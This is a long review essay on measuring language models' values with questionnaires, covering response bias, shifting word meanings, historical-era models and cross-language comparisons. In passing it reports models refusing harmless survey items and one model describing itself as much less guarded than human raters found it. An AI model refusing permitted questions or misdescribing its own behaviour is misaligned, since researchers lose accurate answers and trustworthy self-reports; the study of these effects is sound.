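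In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and the five moral foundations. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

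The scores were related to one another much as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not match what the models did in practical tasks. The researchers asked the models to write reference letters for men and women, to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and to advise people facing moral dilemmas. For sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words such as "warm" and "generous", which can count against applicants for senior jobs.

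Jung and colleagues used only one task for each subject, and counting words in letters is a narrow measure of sexism. Direct questions about women or race may also trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how a model handles sensitive questions. The researchers chose not to run a factor analysis because they saw no justified way to assemble a sample of models.

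Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether differences on value surveys exceed the noise. They gave 12 models ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values. For model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. σ_seed comes from ten runs of one prompt, σ_prompt from 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture from the differences between the models' average answers. If the three values are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so noise exceeds the differences between models. Noise exceeded these differences in 49 of the 117 cases where the ratio could be calculated. The question about abortion had the highest typical ratio,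 1.38. Making the tone of the instructions friendlier or more combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

Refusals also affected the measurements. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is under any wording. Another question, "How important is God", was refused by one model, so the researchers at first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a typical ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can therefore make the answers noisier.

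The ratio applies to a single answer, so it makes studies that average over many prompts look less reliable than they are. If the effects of 30 wordings were independent, averaging over them would reduce the noise from wording by a factor of about 5.5. The average would still depend on which wordings the researchers chose.

Any stable difference between models increases σ_culture, so the "signal" includes response bias and differences in what a word covers as well as culture. If respondents A and B were two of the models, the gap between their answers of 1.5 and 3.0 would count as signal. Nguyen and Ahmad accept this limit and describe the ratio as a check on whether answers are consistent, not on whether they measure culture.

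### How response bias and word meaning combine

Response bias can look like a difference in meaning, and it can also hide one. Respondents A and B rate every act alike, but B uses "violence" more broadly. The example below adds two copies of them that have a response bias. It also adds a reversed question, "How wrong is violence?", answered from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and assumes that an unbiased respondent's answers to the original and reversed questions add up to 11.

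| Respondent | How justifiable? | How wrong? | Estimated tolerance | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A with a bias of +0.5 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B with a bias of −1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

If we ask only the ordinary question, the biased copy of A seems to use "violence" a little more broadly than A, or to tolerate it more. The biased copy of B gives the same answer as A, so the difference in coverage doesn't show. Asking the reversed question as well exposes both biases. The estimated tolerance is 5.5 plus half the difference between the two answers, and the estimated bias is half their sum minus 5.5.

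After this correction, B still seems twice as tolerant as A. To see why, let *c* be the amount by which a respondent's use of the word raises the answer to the ordinary question. The two answers are then θ + c + b and 2m − θ − c + b. Half their difference, added to *m*, gives θ + c. Reversing the question changes the sign of both the trait and the word's effect, so the correction removes the bias but cannot separate the trait from the word's effect. Subtracting a respondent's overall average has the same limitation, since it removes only what all the items share.

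The problem is worse if the reversed question uses a different word. Suppose it is about "peaceful behaviour", which A and B understand identically. B's broad use of "violence" then affects only one of the two answers, by 1.5 points. The correction treats half of this effect as tolerance and half as response bias, so it produces a bias of 0.75 points that B doesn't have.

Bias toward agreement also makes invariance tests harder to interpret. On a scale without reversed items, it raises every answer equally and can be mistaken for a difference in the trait. On a scale with reversed items, it disturbs the correlations, so models may fail an invariance test against people even if both understand every word the same way. The failure to find five personality factors in 2023 is therefore not evidence that models attach unusual meanings to the items.

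### Better models and purpose-built questionnaires

One could argue that the problem will shrink as models improve, and response bias does seem to be lower in the most capable ones. Size made little difference among the open models Meyer and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

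An individual's answers contain random slips, though, which inflate that person's measured bias. Across all instruments with enough items of both kinds, the average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Meyer and colleagues tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and newer ones may be closer to people. But progress is not always steady. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, GPT-4o's answers were much noisier than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. A model with no response bias could also still use "violence" as broadly as B.

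Another reply is to stop borrowing questionnaires from psychology. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that what a score can mean depends on who or what is answering. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has shown that models have these. Lin recommends defining versions of psychological traits that suit computers and providing evidence that each one affects the answers.

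Contreras tried something close to this by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers from 25 models formed five factors, including guardedness and verbosity, with alphas of at least 0.93. About half of the direct statements were reversed, so a uniform bias probably doesn't explain the consistency. The models also answered 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of their responses for the same five qualities.

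The average correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.09. Only verbosity showed much of a correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance. Guardedness is the most informative case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable, yet they correlated at −0.14 with the questionnaire scores. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The models may describe themselves inaccurately, or they and the raters may count different things as guardedness. Contreras did not test the second possibility.

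The questionnaire would have seemed to work better if it had been compared with the judgements of other language models. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user, its scores correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges and at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is only just statistically significant, but if it is real, models may share an idea of helpfulness that people don't, and agreement among models would be poor evidence that a questionnaire works.

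Other new methods change the form of the answer. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) has people and models rank the same value statements against one another, and compares how they trade values off. A general preference for high numbers can't affect a ranking. But someone who counts evictions as violence might still rank "avoiding violence" lower than someone who doesn't. Meyer and colleagues mention two other methods. One collects judgements of more than 100,000 words and separates each model's general bias from its reactions to particular words. The other classifies a model's open-ended answers to many paraphrases of a political statement, which at least reduces dependence on any single wording.

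*GYROval* (2026), a model benchmark based on Welzel's emancipative values, raises a fair objection to demanding full invariance, because the original index fails that test among people across countries. It would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard. But that failure gives no reason to think that models understand the items as any of those people do.

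## Comparing models from different eras

Researchers can't survey people who lived in 1500, but they can give a questionnaire to a language model trained on texts from that time. If they do this with one model per century, differences in the scores could reflect changes in the meanings of the words in the questions as well as changes in values.

### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built such a series for the 13th to 21st centuries. They worry that AI systems will entrench present-day moral beliefs, and wanted training methods that learn from history how such beliefs change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, mostly in English, from digital libraries and legal archives. For each century, they took two sizes of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text, and trained them further on that century's texts.

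The questionnaire began as 1,868 questions from a collection of moral dilemmas, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a survey of worldviews. Rewording them and having a language model write similar ones brought the total to 5,104. They cover 19 dimensions, such as not deceiving people, loyalty to one's group and a traditional view of the world. A model's score on dimension *d* is

φ_d = Σ_x L_xd · m(x)

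Here m(x) is the probability that the model chooses the answer that counts towards the dimension, averaged over several phrasings of question x. L_xd is 1 if the question bears on the dimension and 0 if it doesn't. L_xd is the same for every century, so the formula assumes that a question about loyalty measures loyalty in both 1250 and 2020.

Qiu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, to repair scanning errors in the texts. They instructed it to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English and to skip passages without serious problems. A sample dated 1491 now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die", which is odd in a passage about caring for the dying and may be a mistranslation. Another sample, dated 1269, is an allegory about Francis of Assisi with chapter titles in modern English, so it must come from a much later translation.

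Even a correct translation affects what a century's model can learn. Around 1600, a woman's "honesty" could mean her chastity. If Mistral keeps the word, the model for that century learns to connect honesty with sexual conduct. If Mistral writes "chastity" instead, the connection disappears, and the model's answer to a question about honesty comes closer to what the question's author meant. Translation can therefore reduce semantic drift, but it makes the results depend on how a modern model interprets each passage.

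Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove questions that depend on knowledge of a particular time. Their instructions define a question as "timeless" if someone could have asked it at any time in the past millennium, without reference to particular periods, events or technologies. One of their sample questions is whether it is more important "to be a team player than to express oneself". This may satisfy most of the definition, since it mentions no event or invention, but "team player" is a modern idiom. For much of the millennium, a team was mainly a set of animals harnessed together. A 13th-century model can hardly have learned the phrase from 13th-century texts, so its answer probably depends on what Llama 3 had already learned from modern ones.

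GPT-4 also rated passages for qualities such as religion and liberalism, and Qiu and colleagues trained a simpler program to reproduce the ratings across the whole collection. For liberalism, the program accounted for 64% of the variation in GPT-4's ratings of 21st-century texts, but for the 13th and 14th centuries its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The medieval part of the liberalism curve is therefore of little use. Even a perfect fit would only reproduce GPT-4's idea of liberalism.

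### Why the moral scores hardly change

Qiu and colleagues treated each model's scores as a vector and compared the centuries by cosine similarity. Similarity on worldviews mostly falls as the centuries get further apart, while similarity on the moral foundations stays high across all nine. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history. This is possible, since people in every century have condemned unprovoked cruelty and betrayal, but there are other explanations.

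One problem is that the models are still largely modern. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 38 gigabytes of historical text is only about 10 billion. When someone asked the larger 13th-century model how God and the King are related, it replied that in many monarchies the King "is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern encyclopedia might put it that way, but a 13th-century believer probably wouldn't. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that neither prompting nor further training rids a modern model of anachronism.

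Translation may also have erased differences. An old moral word often combines a description with a judgement, as "cruel" does, and its modern replacement may carry a different judgement. Religious statements probably survive translation better, because a text about God's purposes is still about God's purposes in modern English. This could explain why worldviews vary between the models while moral foundations don't. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

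Cosine similarity can also stay high when priorities change. Suppose one century's average scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The priorities are reversed, but the cosine similarity is 0.90 because all the scores are positive and the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the similarities for a second set of models.

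According to the paper, the first set of models showed limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and further training may not have instilled the full range of a period's values. The mix of sources also changes from century to century. Given these problems and the small amount of historical text, the modern base model probably explains much of the stability in the scores. The stable scores are therefore weak evidence that morality was stable.

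The same uncertainty affects the tests for which Qiu and colleagues built the models. In one test, a training method has to keep an AI system's values close to those of each successive century. The best method scored 7.03 out of a possible 8. If the centuries' own scores are similar, a method could do fairly well without following any change.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model from scratch on old texts avoids starting from a modern base model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of those tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, with a cutoff of 1930.

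Teaching such a model to answer questions can reintroduce modern usage, because the usual method relies on example answers or feedback from a modern model. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues instead allowed only answers whose words appear in a historical source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The answers therefore use old vocabulary, but a modern model influenced which questions they were paired with.

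To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues tested each model on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a description, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For the basic version of TypewriterLM, this average rose from 1.24 for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for events after it, while a modern Llama model's average stayed comparatively flat over the three centuries.

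Some later text still got into the training data. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to a likely source, a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Their filter had dated every volume to that year. They also note that Talkie can name the American president of 1936. Leaked social values are harder to recognise than leaked facts like these. Luo and colleagues warn that finding values from after 1913 would require eliciting particular answers and judging them.

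Dating texts is even harder without printed dates. Liu first tried to build a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff by using a program that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection mostly ended in 1644 but contained 20th-century material. Liu then re-dated and cleaned the books and trained a new model, Lüshi-1840. Its surprise at historical events, measured relative to modern models, starts to rise nearer 1820 than 1840. Checks of the books still found passages written after 1840, which none of the tests on the model revealed.

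A strict cutoff also doesn't give words the meanings they had in the cutoff year. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define words whose meanings changed during industrialisation, it described a "train" as a set of cars drawn by a locomotive, but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. It defined "matches" by the act of matching and left out the kind used to light fires. The training texts cover two centuries, so the model mixes usage from different periods. If a word for harm widened between 1750 and 1900, the model's answer about it may not match what people meant in either year.

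### How well models represent the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. Nearly all the correct answers come from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Most questions specify a context, such as a history of Indian education published by an Indian nationalist in 1922. Some require the model to fill in missing text, and others require a passage that a particular kind of writer could have produced.

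One way to score a model is to check whether it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best on this test. Its basic version chose the authentic answer on 39.5% of the questions about missing text, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on the modern web.

The results were very different when the models wrote their own answers:

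| Model | Missing text | Writing in a given context | Knowledge and inference | Error in apparent date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The first three columns of figures are scores out of 100. On the writing questions, Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that authentic passages average 90. The last column comes from a program that estimates when a passage was written. Modern reasoning models are much better than Talkie at writing in a given context, but people can still recognise their writing as imitation.

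The remaining errors matter for measuring values. Underwood and colleagues found that the strongest models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where the setting doesn't call for it, and women may become excessively pious. A researcher who asked such a model to answer a questionnaire as a Victorian might therefore find a larger change in values than took place. ProgressGym may have the opposite problem, because its modern base model could make the centuries look too similar.

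Underwood and colleagues suggest using a model's probabilities directly, without asking it for an opinion. For instance, researchers could measure how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have been in other decades or genres. But none of the models they tested scored well enough to provide a firm basis for such a study.

### Rewriting a question from 1936

Researchers can also choose questions that make sense in both eras. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, needed such questions for an experiment with 240 people. Half of the participants talked to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5, and all tried to predict how their model would judge several moral issues. Before and after, they rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and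 from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

The researchers began with about 420 survey wordings, many of them from old Gallup polls, and added 44 items from the American General Social Survey. From these they kept 12. Each question had to be understandable to a model from before 1930 and to people today, and had to ask for a judgement instead of a fact or a prediction. The researchers also kept explicit moral vocabulary out of the sentence opening that the model would complete. For example, a 1969 Gallup question about sex before marriage used the word "wrong". The rewritten opening mentions sex before marriage without moral vocabulary, so the model has to supply the judgement.

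In 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman "earning money in business or industry" if she had a husband capable of supporting her. Yakura and colleagues turned this into an unfinished sentence about "a married woman taking a paying job" when her husband can already support the household, which the model must complete with a verdict and a reason. The new version avoids the word "approve", but it also covers jobs outside business and industry, such as those in a school or a private house, so answers to it are not directly comparable with the 1936 poll result.

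Testing the sentences on Talkie revealed problems that a careful reader could easily miss. Talkie treated a sentence beginning "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as being about childbirth, so the researchers added "deliberately". Without that test, they might have recorded a favourable view of childbirth as a favourable view of abortion.

Removing moral words from the questions shifts some of the difficulty to interpreting the answers. In its chosen completion, Talkie described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. This could be a moral condemnation or a prediction that the couple will be unhappy. GPT-5.5 took no side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. The two models therefore answered under different rules.

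Yakura and colleagues regard Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as a sample of the population, so they do not infer from its answers what people in 1930 believed. Published and preserved texts over-represent educated people with institutional connections, and digitisation and training can add distortions. Talkie's answers agreed with the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions, but this comparison is indirect because Gallup's polls began only in 1935. The 12 questions also exaggerate the general difference between the eras, since they all concern contested issues and the two models gave opposing answers to ten of them.

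### Predicting how a country's values change

A modern model can also estimate how a population's values changed, and for recent decades researchers can check the estimates against surveys. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares models' estimates for 40 countries with World Values Survey data from about 1999 to 2023. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus estimated how each country's people would answer ten survey questions. The paper places the survey results and the models' estimates on the same map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

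When the prompt named a country but no year, the models came fairly close to the country's most recent survey result. The average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, while a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. But the estimates were often closer to an older survey than to the latest one. Daryani and colleagues found that, for countries that had moved, the survey closest to the model's estimate was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7 years older for Claude. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

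The models usually got the broad direction of change right but underestimated its size. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate ranged from 45% of the real change (Claude) to 68% (Qwen). But for the four countries that had barely changed, every model estimated more change than the surveys showed.

Most of the countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could get the direction right just by applying this trend everywhere. To test this, Daryani and colleagues compared each change a model estimated with the real change in the same period and with the change in a randomly chosen period. If a model's estimates reflected when a country had changed, they should agree better with the change in the same period. This was clearly the case only for Gemini and, by a narrow margin, Claude. Only Gemini's advantage held up in every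 further check.

Six countries, including India and Japan, had changed direction, which gave 24 chances for the four models to reproduce a reversal. The models succeeded in four of the 24 cases. Success required a sharp turn at the right time and at least half of the real movement.

The survey record is an imperfect standard. The ten questions include Inglehart's materialism test, whose results depend partly on inflation. Another question asks people to choose up to five important qualities for children to learn, and its list grew from ten to eleven in the latest round. If the public's understanding of a question also changed, a model that estimated the change in values correctly could seem to underestimate it. But this is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because it would not make the models estimate change in countries where the surveys show none.

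### Successive releases of one model

Companies that release a new model every few months can give each version the same questionnaire and plot the scores. General English usage changes little in a few months, and the training texts of successive versions probably overlap heavily, so for most words, drift in the training texts is likely to account for only a small part of any difference between their scores.

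But a company can change a model's usage abruptly during the later stages of training. Suppose a new set of guidelines for the people who rate its answers defines "violence" to include public insults, damage to property and evictions. The new version may then use the word as respondent B does, while its predecessor used it as A does. Suppose too that the new version is stricter about some of the seven acts:

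| Act | Old version's rating | New version's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a spouse | 1 | 1 |
| Setting fire to an occupied house | 1 | 1 |
| Punching a stranger | 2 | 1 |
| Slapping a child | 2 | 1 |
| Insulting a colleague in public | 4 (not violence) | 3 |
| Smashing a shop window | 5 (not violence) | 4 |
| Evicting a family | 6 (not violence) | 5 |
| Average for acts it calls violence | 1.5 | 2.3 |

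The new version is stricter about five acts and more lenient about none, but its score for tolerance of violence rises from 1.5 to 2.3. A company that tracked only the general question would conclude that the model had become more tolerant. If the company had also withdrawn the old version, outside researchers could no longer test which acts that version classified as violence.

A model's release date is also a poor guide to which period's usage it reflects. Luo and colleagues cite research finding that models' effective knowledge cutoffs differ from the ones developers report. Like TypewriterLM, a new commercial model learns from text written over many years. The lags that Daryani and colleagues found are in models' estimates of public opinion rather than their use of words, but they still show that a model released in 2026 doesn't necessarily describe the world of 2026.

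When a questionnaire asks a model to answer as a person from a particular time or place, a difference between versions may also reflect skill at imitation. On Chronologic's questions about writing in a given context, GPT-4o scored 26.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. If the two gave different answers as a voter in 1900, the newer model might just be better at imitating such a voter. Response bias can change between versions too, as Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to choose the middle of the scale suggests.

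### Written standards

Some companies also publish documents that describe the values their models should have. The meanings of the words in such a document can change even if nobody edits it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic writes that it generally intends words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical" to have their ordinary meaning. It acknowledges that this is simplest if everyday ethical language refers to something definite that is the same for all speakers, and that the truth may be more complicated.

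Relying on ordinary meaning has clear advantages over a list of definitions, which would leave out unforeseen cases and contain further words that need interpretation. But ordinary meaning depends on whose usage counts and from what period, and there are several possible choices.

If the authors' usage determines what a word means, a reader in 2036 should interpret "harm" as Anthropic's staff did in January 2026. Some of Anthropic's guidance supports this reading. Where the text needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most coherent version of the document, taking into account the authors' explanations and broader intentions. This ties the words' meaning to when they were written, though the authors may not all have agreed on what counted as "harm".

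If the standard follows the public's current usage, it changes along with the language. If people begin to call milder acts harmful, the model has to avoid more acts, even though nobody decided to change the rule. As with concept creep, the cause could be greater moral concern or only a change in vocabulary.

In practice, a model applies the words in its constitution as it learned them in training. That usage comes from texts of many periods and from the company's examples and feedback, and it can change with every release. Two versions trained on the same constitution may therefore follow somewhat different rules. This holds even if "good" refers to the same thing for everyone, as some moral realists believe, because a model can act only on what it takes the word to cover.

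Suppose auditors check 1,000 of a model's conversations for violations of a rule against causing harm. Using "harm" as people did in 2026, they find 10. Years later, other auditors check the same conversations, count milder injuries as harm too, and find 25. If a newer model has 18 violations per 1,000 conversations under the broader definition, it looks worse than the old model, whose published figure is 10, even though the old model had 25 under the same definition.

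## Comparing answers across languages, dialects and communities

Models from different eras differ in their training, but a multilingual chatbot uses the same trained network for English and Chinese prompts. Its scores on value questionnaires still usually change with the language.

### One model in several languages

Aksoy gave the 36 items of the MFQ-2 to four models that are now old (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The models' moral profiles varied considerably between languages. Some models adapted to the cultural setting, while others showed biases that Aksoy links to the make-up of their training data. The MFQ-2's developers had tested it in 25 human populations, and Aksoy counts its measurement invariance among its advantages, but invariance among people doesn't show that the items work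 the same way for a model in every language.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers in Chinese and English in more detail. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each model answered every item five times in each language, with each item sent in a separate request.

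The models scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity in Chinese, and lower on fairness. A general tendency to choose higher numbers in Chinese can't explain this, because it would have raised fairness too. A weaker tendency to choose extreme answers might explain part of it. Shao and colleagues list the 12 traits on which the models scored furthest from the middle of the scale, and report a direction of change for eight of them. Six of the eight, including purity and fairness, moved towards the middle in Chinese. Instrumental harm (accepting harm to some people for the greater good) and moral disengagement (making excuses for wrongdoing) moved further away from it.

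The models also left more items unanswered in English (17.2%) than in Chinese (9.5%), even after five attempts. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, the rates were 34.1% and 6.5%. This affects the scores because the researchers averaged only the items a model answered. Suppose a model would give the same ratings in both languages on a six-item loyalty scale, 2 on three items and 4 on the other three. If it answers every item in Chinese, its Chinese score is 3. If it declines two of the items it would rate 2 in English, its English score is (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.5.

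Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in a further comparison that used only items a model had answered in both languages. A subset of the items accounted for most of the language effect, and the affected items varied between models. As they point out, this is not a conventional DIF analysis, because it doesn't adjust for the latent trait. It shows which answers changed, but not whether the changes came from the trait or from the items.

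A program trained to tell the models apart by their English answers and non-answers could still identify them from their Chinese ones up to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

Language can also have a small effect. In *GYROval*, models choose between two acceptable courses of action in 224 invented situations. One scale measures the share of choices that favour emancipative values over obedience, and the other measures the share that favour secular values over religious ones. Eleven models answered in both English and Russian, and their scores differed between the two languages by an average of 0.029 on the first scale and 0.036 on the second. The model's role made a much bigger difference. Across all 20 models in the English test, the average share was 0.573 when the model acted for a user and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour. An earlier study by the same team,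 with six models and five languages, found that a model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. The two studies used different value theories, question formats and models, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at moral judgements of described situations instead of questionnaire answers. They tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in six languages. Their situations came from two English collections and one Chinese collection, which they translated by machine, and from UniMoral, whose situations and human judgements were collected separately in each language. They measured how well the models matched the human judgements with the weighted F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. On UniMoral, the scores were:

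| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

English also came first on the English collections. On the Chinese collection, Russian came first with 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish. Chinese therefore had no advantage from being the original language.

### Values, meaning or competence

There are at least three ways to explain why a model answers differently in two languages. It may have learned different values from the texts in each language. The translated question may mean something different. Or the model may understand one of the languages less well. Different evidence would support each explanation:

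| Explanation | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Different values | The difference remains when questions describe particular acts, and it also appears in what the model does |
| Different meaning | The difference is largest for items with certain words and shrinks when descriptions of acts replace those words |
| Lower competence | The model also gets facts about the situation wrong or contradicts itself, and it improves with more training in the language |

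The scores alone may not show whether a word's meaning differs between languages or the model has misunderstood one of them. Suppose a model gives each of the seven acts in the violence example the same rating in two languages. In English it uses "violence" as respondent A does, but the equivalent word in the other language covers everything that B includes, so its score rises from 1.5 to 3.0. Suppose instead that the word covers the same acts in both languages, but the model fails to understand the second language in three cases out of eight and picks a number from 1 to 10 at random. Random picks average 5.5, so its score is 5/8 × 1.5 + 3/8 × 5.5, which is also 3.0. Repeating the question would expose random guessing, because the answers would be scattered, but not a misunderstanding that occurs every time.

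Some of Farid and colleagues' results point to differences in competence across languages. In one of their situations, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. One model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable, saying that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her would be pointless. Those are reasons to stop, so the verdict looks like confusion rather than a different moral view. In Hindi the model gave no usable answer.

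The Hindi score of 0.32 is also suspicious. If the correct answers are evenly split between two options and a model always chooses the same one, its F1 score is 2/3 for that option and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.33. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The low score could therefore come from a fixed preference for one option or from unusable answers, and in either case it would be weak evidence about values.

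If competence is the problem, larger models should do better in the weaker languages. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 to 27 billion parameters brought especially large gains in Arabic and Hindi. But the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in those two languages than some of the smaller Gemma 4 models.

There is only weak evidence that models adopt a community's values along with its language. Farid and colleagues tested whether the MFQ-2 scores of UniMoral's human annotators predicted the models' choices in the same language. Concern for care was not a significant predictor in any language, and no moral foundation was a significant predictor in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 situations per language, the test could easily miss a weak relationship, but it does not support the idea that asking in Hindi brings out the values of Hindi speakers. The explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B,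 gave for its judgements were also fairly similar across languages. Another model rated them as based mainly on consequences in five languages and on duties in Hindi.

Farid and colleagues doubt that translation is the main cause of English's lead, since English also came first on UniMoral, which needed no translation. This rules out errors by the translation program, but the UniMoral situations differ between languages, so the Hindi ones may be harder or more contested.

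They also compared the translated situations with the originals using LaBSE, a program that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors. In plots of ten situations at a time, the versions of each situation lay close together. This check would reveal a garbled translation, but it would probably miss a word that covers more acts in one language than in another, because the rest of the sentence would keep the vectors close.

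Translation seems to preserve single words less well. The researchers also translated a dictionary of moral words into five languages and back into English. The average cosine similarity between the original and returned words ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. Some of this loss may be harmless, as when a word comes back as a close synonym.

Studies by Farid and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues show that models' answers change with the language. Neither group asked the models which acts a moral word covers in each language, so their results do not separate a change in meaning from a change in values.

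### Translated questions with right answers

Arithmetic makes part of the problem easier to isolate, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in two translated tests of ability. In the first test, 102 models answered the 250 arithmetic word problems of MGSM in 11 languages. In the second, 103 models answered 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, which covers subjects such as medicine and business, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

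A DIF analysis usually compares different groups of people, but here the same models took every version of the test. Because a whole test may be harder in one language, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in another language than in English, after allowing for the overall difference in difficulty.

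| Test | Items with significant DIF (average) | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item in English, translation changes that chance by an average of about 22 percentage points across both tests. For items with significant DIF, the change is about 38 points.

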